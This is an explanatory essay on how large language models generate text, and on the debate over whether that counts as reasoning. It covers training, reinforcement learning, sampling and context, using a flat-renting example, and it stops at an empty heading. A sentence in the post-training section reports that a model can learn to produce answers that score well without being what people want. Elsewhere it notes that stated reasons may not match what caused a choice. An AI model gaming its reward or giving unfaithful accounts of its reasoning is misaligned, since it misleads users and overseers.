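# How large language models generate text, and the argument that this is not reasoning or decision-making

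## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such a model to write their answers one token at a time. Many critics conclude from this that a chatbot's fluent explanations are not evidence of reasoning or decision-making, and that social scientists shouldn't use language models as stand-ins for people.

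Suppose a user describes two flats to a chatbot and asks which to rent. The one on Mill Street costs €1,150 a month, is ten minutes from the office and has a patch of damp in the bedroom. The one on Park Road costs €980, is dry, and is forty minutes away by bus. The chatbot replies that Park Road saves €170 a month, that damp tends to get worse, that the bus ride is a drawback but leaves time to read, and that on balance Park Road is the better choice.

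If a friend gave this answer, most people would assume that the friend had weighed up rent, damp and travel and reached the verdict that way. It's much less clear what the chatbot's list of reasons shows about how its choice came about. Perhaps the network compared the flats in some form, and that comparison produced the verdict. But the verdict could also have come from something not on the list, such as the order in which the user described the flats, and the reply would have read the same. Or the network may have made no comparison and produced the reply because text like it tends to follow text like the user's question.

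Arguments about such replies tend to treat three separate questions as one: how the text is produced, whether the written reasons match what caused the choice (researchers call this faithfulness), and whether the process counts as reasoning or deciding. Two people could agree on every calculation behind the Park Road recommendation and still disagree about whether it was a decision, because they mean different things by the word.

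### Tokens, weights and context

Developers fix the full list of tokens, the vocabulary, before training starts. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives "un", "believ" and "able" as examples of tokens that are only pieces of a word, and defines a language model as a function:

$$p_\theta : V^{\text{Fin}} \to \Delta(V)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $V^{\text{Fin}}$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, and $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over $V$. The function takes any finite sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

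$\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units and a weight as the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights when the network's output differs from the desired output. In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then changes the model's behaviour using example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct results. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so the question about the flats doesn't change them.

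The context, meaning all the text that goes into the function, changes from one moment to the next. It includes the conversation and the model's own output so far, and usually also instructions that the user never sees. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) explains why early chatbots needed hidden text. A bare model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Developers therefore put a passage in front that presents the text as a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant, which makes an answer the likely continuation. (Post-training now produces much of this effect.) For this reason, Shanahan wants readers to distinguish the model, which does one narrow job, from the larger system that the user talks to.

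The system uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the context and runs the function again. "Likely" therefore describes each token given everything before it, and an answer made of likely tokens can be very unlikely as a whole. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) gives the example that fifty words in a row, each with a probability of 0.8, have a joint probability of $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.000014. The user who asks about the flats again may well get different reasons, and perhaps a different flat.

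A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain of thought before answering. The chain consists of ordinary tokens, which join the context like any others. The reply about flats contains a short chain of thought. By the time the model computes the token after "on balance", the sentences about damp and rent are already part of its input, so they can influence the verdict. If the reply had opened with "Park Road" and given its reasons afterwards, those sentences could not have influenced the name. Even when the reasons come first, though, they may not affect the output.

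### The argument in five steps

Critics have put the argument in many ways, and its best-known label is "stochastic parrot", a 2021 phrase for a system that recombines word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A language model outputs likely continuations of its context.
2. Which continuations are likely depends on the training text and on the context.
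3. Text that looks like reasoning is itself a likely continuation, at least where the context calls for advice or an explanation.
4. So the appearance of such text is no evidence that any deliberation took place.
5. So the model neither reasons nor decides.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Liu's notes chronicle mathematicians' work with AI up to the November 2026 announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Liu still calls a language model "at bottom, a machine for continuing text". So someone can accept this description without having a low opinion of what the model can do.

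Step 2 is easy to misread. Shanahan gives the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and points out that we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. So is "the Shire" when the prompt is about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, although one answer is about the real world and the other about a novel. Shanahan explicitly rejects the idea that the model looks up old sentences and pastes them together. Nobody had ever written about these two flats at these two rents, so the model had no existing answer to copy. "Likely" means likely according to the finished model, and post-training changes which words are likely. In Shanahan's account, after training on human ratings, they are the ones that users and raters would approve of.

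*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the stronger claim that even a model trained to answer questions has only ever learned to predict which tokens follow which. This is a fair description of training on example answers, but it fits less well when developers reward a model for getting a sum right, because the reward then depends on the result rather than on matching existing text.

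*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), by Floridi, Morley and colleagues, illustrates step 3. A user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The reply mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then says the battery is the most likely cause "based on your description", though the user had described only a cold morning. People who write explanations very often list some candidates and then choose one, so a model trained on their writing will also produce a sentence that chooses one, whether or not anything has been decided. The reply about the flat has the same structure, including the small concession about the bus ride.

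### No evidence of reasoning, and evidence of no reasoning

Step 4 is a claim about what an observer can learn from the text, while step 5 is a much stronger claim about the process that produced it. The two sound alike, and people often move from one to the other without noticing.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the gap plain. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the network compared the flats and that the comparison produced the verdict. Let $E$ be the fact that the reply contains a sensible-looking list of reasons. Then:

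$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

If step 3 is right, we should expect the list even without any comparison, so $P(E \mid \text{not } D)$ is high. $P(E \mid D)$ is also high, so the fraction in the middle is close to 1 and the odds after reading the list are about the same as before, which is step 4. Step 5 requires the odds to be close to zero, and a fraction close to 1 can't move them there. Someone who thought deliberation fairly probable before reading the reply should still think so afterwards.

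Similarly, an examiner who hears a student recite a proof exactly as the textbook prints it can't tell from the recital whether the student understands the proof.

To get from step 4 to step 5, a critic needs a further premise, roughly that a process which produces likely text can't also be reasoning. Steps 1 to 3 don't supply this premise, because they describe which outputs go with which inputs but not how the network gets from one to the other. In the flat reply, €170 is a likely continuation because it's the correct difference between the two rents. The network might have carried out something like a subtraction, or it might have drawn on a stored association between those numbers. Both would produce the same token, so an observer would have to look inside the network, or vary the numbers, to tell which it was.

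Shanahan comes close to accepting step 4 but does not accept step 5. In Shanahan's view, a model that appears to reason correctly does so by mimicking well-formed arguments in its training text or prompt. But Shanahan denies having argued that a system based on a language model could never, in principle, deserve to be described in terms of reason. To fully trust a pure language model's arguments, we would have to reverse engineer the model and find out whether some mechanism inside it really follows the logic.

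Floridi and colleagues accept step 5, at least for abductive reasoning, which infers a cause from its effects. They support it by claiming that the process involves no explicit logical rules, no deliberate testing of hypotheses and no check against the world. Those claims may be right, but they need separate evidence, which the five steps don't provide. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) rejects step 5, arguing that simulating a human reasoning process can itself be a valid way of reasoning, even without a full understanding of the concepts involved. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning or deciding, since Floridi and colleagues grant that choosing the next token is an inference in a purely statistical sense.

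Step 4 works well for the flats because advice about renting is so familiar that a plausible list of reasons would have appeared whether or not $D$ was true. It works less well for a correct solution to a hard problem unlike anything in the training text. In that case, $P(E \mid \text{not } D)$ may be quite small, so the text might be some evidence for $D$.

### Why the difference matters

Someone who relies on a chatbot's advice needs only step 4. The user can check the reasons in the reply, by redoing the arithmetic or having a surveyor look at the damp, and they may be excellent reasons whatever produced them. But the user can't tell from the list what the recommendation depended on. Suppose the landlord on Mill Street offers to fix the damp. The reply suggests this would matter a lot, but to find out, the user would have to ask again in a fresh conversation with the damp gone, and do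 so several times because the answers vary.

A user who jumps to step 5 may throw the advice away, which is also a mistake. A pocket calculator gives good answers without deliberating. Rejecting step 5 doesn't make the list trustworthy as an explanation either, since people do reason and still give wrong accounts of why they chose something.

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals follow specified behaviour and a researcher studies the collective result. Traditionally, the researcher writes the behaviour as rules, for example that a household moves once rent passes 40% of its income. The newer method replaces the rules with a language model given a prompt such as "you are a 34-year-old nurse with one child". The model's output then determines which flat the nurse takes. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), an early survey of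 the method, credited such agents with stronger reasoning and better-informed decisions. The model can also produce a convincing explanation of each choice on request.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn against being persuaded by that prose. Their "Fluency Fallacy" is the failure of human evaluators to tell causally valid decisions from invalid ones when both come with fluent justifications. One remedy they propose is to remove the justifications and judge the agents by logs of their actions, such as payments, locations and votes. This advice depends only on step 4 and holds even if the agents do reason.

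How much a researcher should worry depends on what the simulation is for. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a pattern from explaining how it arises. A forecast of where nurses will live may need only outputs that match observed ones. Explaining why they live there requires a plausible mechanism, and so does predicting the effects of an untried policy, such as a new rent cap, because there are no observed outcomes to check against. The paper quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which give correct products but not by the method most people use. In a simulation, the language model computes a probability distribution over tokens. The modeller interprets this as a nurse choosing a flat, and that interpretation needs its own justification.

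So refuting step 5 would be of limited help to the researcher, because a model could reason flawlessly about flats and still not choose as nurses do, and what matters in a simulation is how closely its choices match theirs. Taillandier and colleagues leave open whether the present limits of simulated people come from next-token prediction itself or only from current models, and they want systematic benchmarks to settle the question.

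## How training turns text into a model

Before pretraining, the weights are random numbers and the network's probabilities are useless. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, using mostly ordinary text. Few developers publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Only about 1.6 billion of those tokens, or one in 2,900, were used in post-training.

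### Predicting the next token

Suppose one of the documents contains the sentence "The bedroom wall was damp". A program first cuts it into tokens (for simplicity, let each word be one token). The network receives "The bedroom wall was" and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The true next token is "damp", and the network gives it a probability of 0.25. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

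$$\ell = -\ln 0.25 \approx 1.386$$

The loss is 0 if the network assigns the correct next token a probability of 1 and about 4.6 if it assigns that token 0.01, so the loss is largest when the network puts nearly all its probability on the wrong tokens.

Next comes gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out how fast the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. These rates of change together form the gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

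$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the new weights give "damp" a probability of 0.5, the loss is now $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. In practice, a single update usually lowers the loss much less, partly because the program averages the gradient over many passages before changing the weights.

Every token in a passage takes its turn as the target. For a passage $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is the sum:

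$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The total loss on a passage equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole passage. For each prediction, the model receives the actual preceding text, even where its own predictions differed.

If "damp" follows those four words in a quarter of all cases, the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of exactly 0.25, so greater certainty doesn't always lower the loss. A false sentence that appears often enough will get a high probability, because the loss doesn't measure truth.

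But the text also contains sums, proofs and computer programs. Memorizing sums and learning to subtract both lower the loss, though only the second helps with sums the network wasn't trained on. So we can't tell from the training objective alone which of them produced the €170 in the reply about the flats.

### What the weights keep

OLMo-2-32B has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 144 tokens for each weight, so it can't hold a full copy of the text. Some wording does survive, and OLMoTrace is a tool for finding it. It searches a response for the longest stretches that appear word for word anywhere in the training data. It keeps the stretches whose tokens are jointly the rarest, which favours long and unusual wording, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one.

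In one test, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in several documents. A story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien contained "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and one line of its working appears verbatim in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. It would fit into hundreds of problems, so the match doesn't show that the model copied the solution.

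Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The model might have written the same words without it. A document can also influence the output without matching it exactly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper on tracing program code, tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke a match, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind another method on a score of how high the true source ranked.

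Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to get closer to causes. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changed, which nobody can afford to do millions of times. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

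Here $f$ measures how probable the answer is under the model, $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Roughly, a document scores high if training on it would make the answer more likely.

The researchers applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 questions that needed simple mathematics, such as $(7-4) \times 7$ or the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

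For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find documents in the sample that contained a step of the working, but these ranked too low to reach the top 500. The high-ranking documents often showed how to do that kind of problem. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers were. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly showed no such pattern.

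If this carries over to the flats, the documents that most influenced the answer "€170" would mostly be ones that demonstrate subtraction, rather than ones that happen to contain that figure. That is a problem for the view that the model looks up answers. But the evidence comes from very easy mathematics, and the 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues admit that the sample could have missed rare but decisive documents, although they find this unlikely for problems as basic as subtraction. They also didn't study post-training, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers.

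*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract, structured data with no real-world content improved their later pretraining on language, code or mathematics. Whatever the weights retained from the first stage can't have been useful facts or phrases, because the abstract data contained none.

### From prediction to reward

A model that has only been pretrained, which researchers call a base model, is a poor assistant. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 opinion column in The Argument, gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When asked who was president in 1880, GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned and later entered Congress.

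The simplest remedy is to train on example answers. The loss is calculated as before, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies, and usually only the tokens of the reply count toward the loss. The model still learns to predict text, but somebody wrote or selected that text for this purpose.

Training on human preferences takes the model further from the corpus. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers score well, even if no rater has written such an answer. The score only approximates what people want, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that the language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being what people want.

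For mathematics and programming there is often a better option, which is to let a program check the result. The checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the objective as:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \mathcal{V}(x, y) \right] \right]$$

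Here $x$ is a problem from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the model writes, $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the checker. Training raises $J$, the average reward. The formula contains no reference text, so the model can receive full reward for a derivation that nobody has written before.

A common method for doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem $G$ times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which compares its reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

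$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

If two out of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then changes the weights in the direction $\hat{A}_i \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which makes every token of a correct attempt more likely in its context and every token of a wrong attempt less likely. If a correct attempt contains a mistake, the tokens of that mistake also become more likely.

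Pretraining and reinforcement learning use nearly the same step, which follows the gradient of a log-probability. Pretraining always raises the probability of text from the corpus, while reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of text the model generated, depending on the checker's result.

That small change in the procedure greatly changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose 90% of web pages give the same wrong answer to a puzzle and the rest give the right one. In pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9. If a checker then rewards only correct answers, the expected reward is the probability of the right answer, and training pushes that probability from 0.1 towards 1, so it no longer matches the answer's frequency in the corpus.

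The Argument concludes that Claude and ChatGPT are not "simply next-token predictors". A reader's comment calls this ignorant, because models output next-token predictions at every stage of training, and fine-tuning only shifts them. The reader is right about the form of the output, but a prediction is normally a prediction of something, and after reinforcement learning there is no independent text for the model to predict. The output is more accurately called a distribution over next tokens, shaped first by a corpus and then by rewards.

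They also disagree about where the abilities come from. The column attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour to post-training, while the comment places almost all of the information in the base model. Researchers have debated a version of this question since early 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the model that started much of that argument. Its developers trained a first version, R1-Zero, from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, says the model earned rule-based rewards for correct results and for keeping to a set format.

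*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero became good at reasoning tasks, but that its text was hard to read and mixed languages. The base model was trained on a great deal of English and Chinese. Few human authors switch between them halfway through a proof, but a checker that scores only the answer and the format does not penalize a model for doing so.

For the finished model, R1, the developers added several stages:

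1. They collected thousands of example responses with readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model write many solutions, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects and trained on the roughly 800,000 samples that resulted.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, this time with rewards for human preferences as well.

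So human examples, checked results and the model's own selected output all shaped R1's chains of thought. R1-Zero shows that rewards for results can produce strong reasoning performance without worked examples in post-training, but it does not show whether DeepSeek-V3-Base already had the ability.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't teach a model to solve new problems. If it did, they reasoned, the trained model should beat its base model even when both get many attempts. They compared the two using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

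The trained model beat the base model when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base model overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and training raises the rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. Average success on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each one ($1 - 0.98^{256}$), while the trained model can solve only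 the first.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning paths more likely without creating new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

If reinforcement learning adds as little as this result suggests, a model trained only to predict text could already write correct solutions to competition problems, though not reliably. Critics of language models sometimes welcome the result, but it can be used both for and against their view.

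The first objection is that, with enough attempts, a base model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, where they counted an attempt only if its chain of thought was also correct. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 attempts.

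Their theory explains why rewarding answers alone might improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the chance that a chain of thought is correct, and let correct chains reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with probability $\beta$. For a large group of attempts, the average advantage of a correct chain approaches:

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, so correct chains become more common even though nobody checks them. But Yue and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning makes correct chains more common. The new count is stronger evidence, but it relied on another language model to judge the chains. Yue and colleagues had read chains by hand for a few of the hardest problems. On an easy benchmark, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain. Lucky guesses probably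 explain some of the base model's success, but the hand checks make it unlikely that guesses explain most of it.

Two studies from October 2026 support Yue and colleagues on ordinary mathematics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from and separated three sources of improvement: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled again or read the solutions. The starting models could all already write long chains of thought, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

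Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its token with the RL-trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Training had raised accuracy from 10% to 19%, and these replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. So the base model could do most of the work but lacked a small number of choices about how to proceed. Those choices weren't trivial, since fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't have the same effect.

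The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual operations on strings of letters and then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than any in the training. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that, on chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to combine skills only if earlier training had included some combined examples.

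*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes how new procedures formed in a small model. The model learned rules for shortening strings, for example that "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". During reinforcement learning, it began to turn "bae" directly into "a", a valid combination of the two rules. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it solved problems within 16 attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also learned the invalid steps in those attempts.

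They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits, and it again found valid shortcuts that its starting version rarely produced. The problems were hard mainly because a step-by-step solution didn't fit into the token limit, so Yang would attribute some of the gain to finishing within the limit. Still, the shortcuts were real procedures, and the model applied one kind correctly on 7 of 9 circuits although its training had never demonstrated or required it.

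Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, the trained models did no better than the base model when each had 128 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, improved performance even on problems of up to 20 operations. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found little new ability after reinforcement learning, since pretraining had already covered standard mathematics and coding so well. The models had only 100 million weights, so the explanation is plausible for large systems but not established.

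When a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, every reward in GRPO equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it about 0.5 points lower. The teacher's solutions contributed to the gain, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can create an ability. It does suggest that the ceiling Yue and colleagues found is specific to a particular training recipe, and that developers can raise it with very few examples.

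## How a conversation becomes the next word

Since the weights stay fixed after training, one chat can differ from another only because of the context or chance. Suppose the user with the two flats writes back that the landlord on Mill Street will now fix the damp, and asks whether this changes the recommendation.

### One row of tokens

The network receives a conversation as a single row of tokens. Chat software builds the row with a template that marks each message with a role, traditionally system, user or assistant. The row ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which makes a reply the natural continuation, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model then produces tokens, and the software stops it when a special end token appears.

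For the new question, the row contains the developer's hidden instructions, the original question, the reply that recommended Park Road and the message about the landlord's offer. It may also contain much more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds its input. The input starts with a system message, descriptions of the available tools and a set of instructions, followed by notes about file permissions and the user's computer, and then the user's first message.

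### From the row to scores

The network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the part of a layer that brings information from earlier positions into later ones. From the vector at each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

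$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d$ is the length of a query. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a small example with the words "refund order please". The query at "please" has a similarity of 0.5 with the key for "refund", 1.0 with the key for "order" and 0.2 with its own key. The resulting weights are 30.9%, 44.0% and 25.1%, so the output at "please" mixes information from all three words. A real network does this in many "attention heads" per layer, each with its own weights, and does further calculations between rounds of attention.

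To score the next token, the network uses only the final vector at the last position, $h$. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_i$ and a number $b_i$, both fixed by training, and its score is:

$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$$

Since $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the same in every chat, the score for "Mill" changes between contexts only because $h$ changes. If the network compares the flats at all, it must do so in the layers that produce $h$, because the scoring step is too simple to compare them.

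### From scores to a word

Say the reply has reached "With the damp gone, I would choose", and only three tokens are in the running: "Mill" with a score of 2, "Park" with 1 and "neither" with 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network. At $T=1$, the three exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A lower temperature favours the leading token more strongly, and a higher one evens out the probabilities:

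| Temperature | "Mill" | "Park" | "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 selects "Mill", one from 0.665 to 0.910 selects "Park", and anything higher selects "neither". A draw of 0.70 therefore selects "Park" at temperature 1 but "Mill" at temperature 0.5, although the network computed the same scores in both cases.

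Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and a temperature of 1, "Mill" and "Park" remain, and their probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which can make the text repetitive.

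Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that changes temperature, top-k or top-p from the default, so a researcher can't use these settings to switch off the randomness. Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. This changes how the computer rounds intermediate results, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

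The same network can run greedily, with no random draw, so Hydari and Iqbal think it imprecise to call a model inherently random. The draw therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot decides nothing. It does make a single reply a poor guide to the probabilities behind it. In this example, about a quarter of users who asked the same question would get "Park", with no way of knowing that "Mill" was more probable.

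The software adds the chosen token to the row, and the network computes new scores. After "Park", the likely continuations are reasons for choosing Park Road, perhaps the €170 again, even if "Park" had a low score and was drawn by chance. The loop never ranks complete replies, and it couldn't rank them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of 20 tokens. The network may still prepare for later words while it computes the current one, but only experiments on its activations (the intermediate numbers) can show whether it does.

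### What carries over between turns

By default, Anthropic's programming interface keeps no record of the conversation, so the developer sends the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. An option in testing stores the history on Anthropic's side for a short time, so the developer sends only new messages. The developer can also write the earlier assistant messages, which "don't have to come from Claude". Someone could replace the reply about Park Road with one that recommends Mill Street, and the network would compute the next reply from the altered history. If the user then asked why the model had recommended Mill Street, it might well give reasons for a recommendation it never made.

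Recomputing every vector for every new token would be wasteful, so the software caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. This works because each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so adding text at the end doesn't change the earlier keys and values. Services can also reuse this computation between turns if the new input begins with exactly the old one. If the cache is lost, the network can rebuild it from the text.

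Even so, the cache is a problem for the idea that the network starts from bare words at every token. Later positions can use what the network computed at "damp" through the cached keys and values. A comparison of the flats could therefore build up over many tokens without appearing in the text.

Some of the text that carries over is also hidden from the user. In Bolin's example, Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, along with a readable summary. Long conversations are also limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, which is a million for Claude Opus 5. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter version. If that version left out the damp, the model could not take it into account.

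This chat doesn't change the model's weights, so it won't help the next person who asks about damp unless the developer later trains a model on it.

Products that seem to remember their users normally do so by adding text to the context. A program saves a note such as "has asthma" from a chat in March and adds it to the context in November, where it may tip the recommendation towards the dry flat. Researchers can give simulated people a past in the same way. Search and other tools also work through the context. The model writes a request in a set format, such as one for the bus timetable. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the network runs again. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can lead to a different request, a different result and eventually a different action, such as granting a customer a refund.

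### Learning from the context

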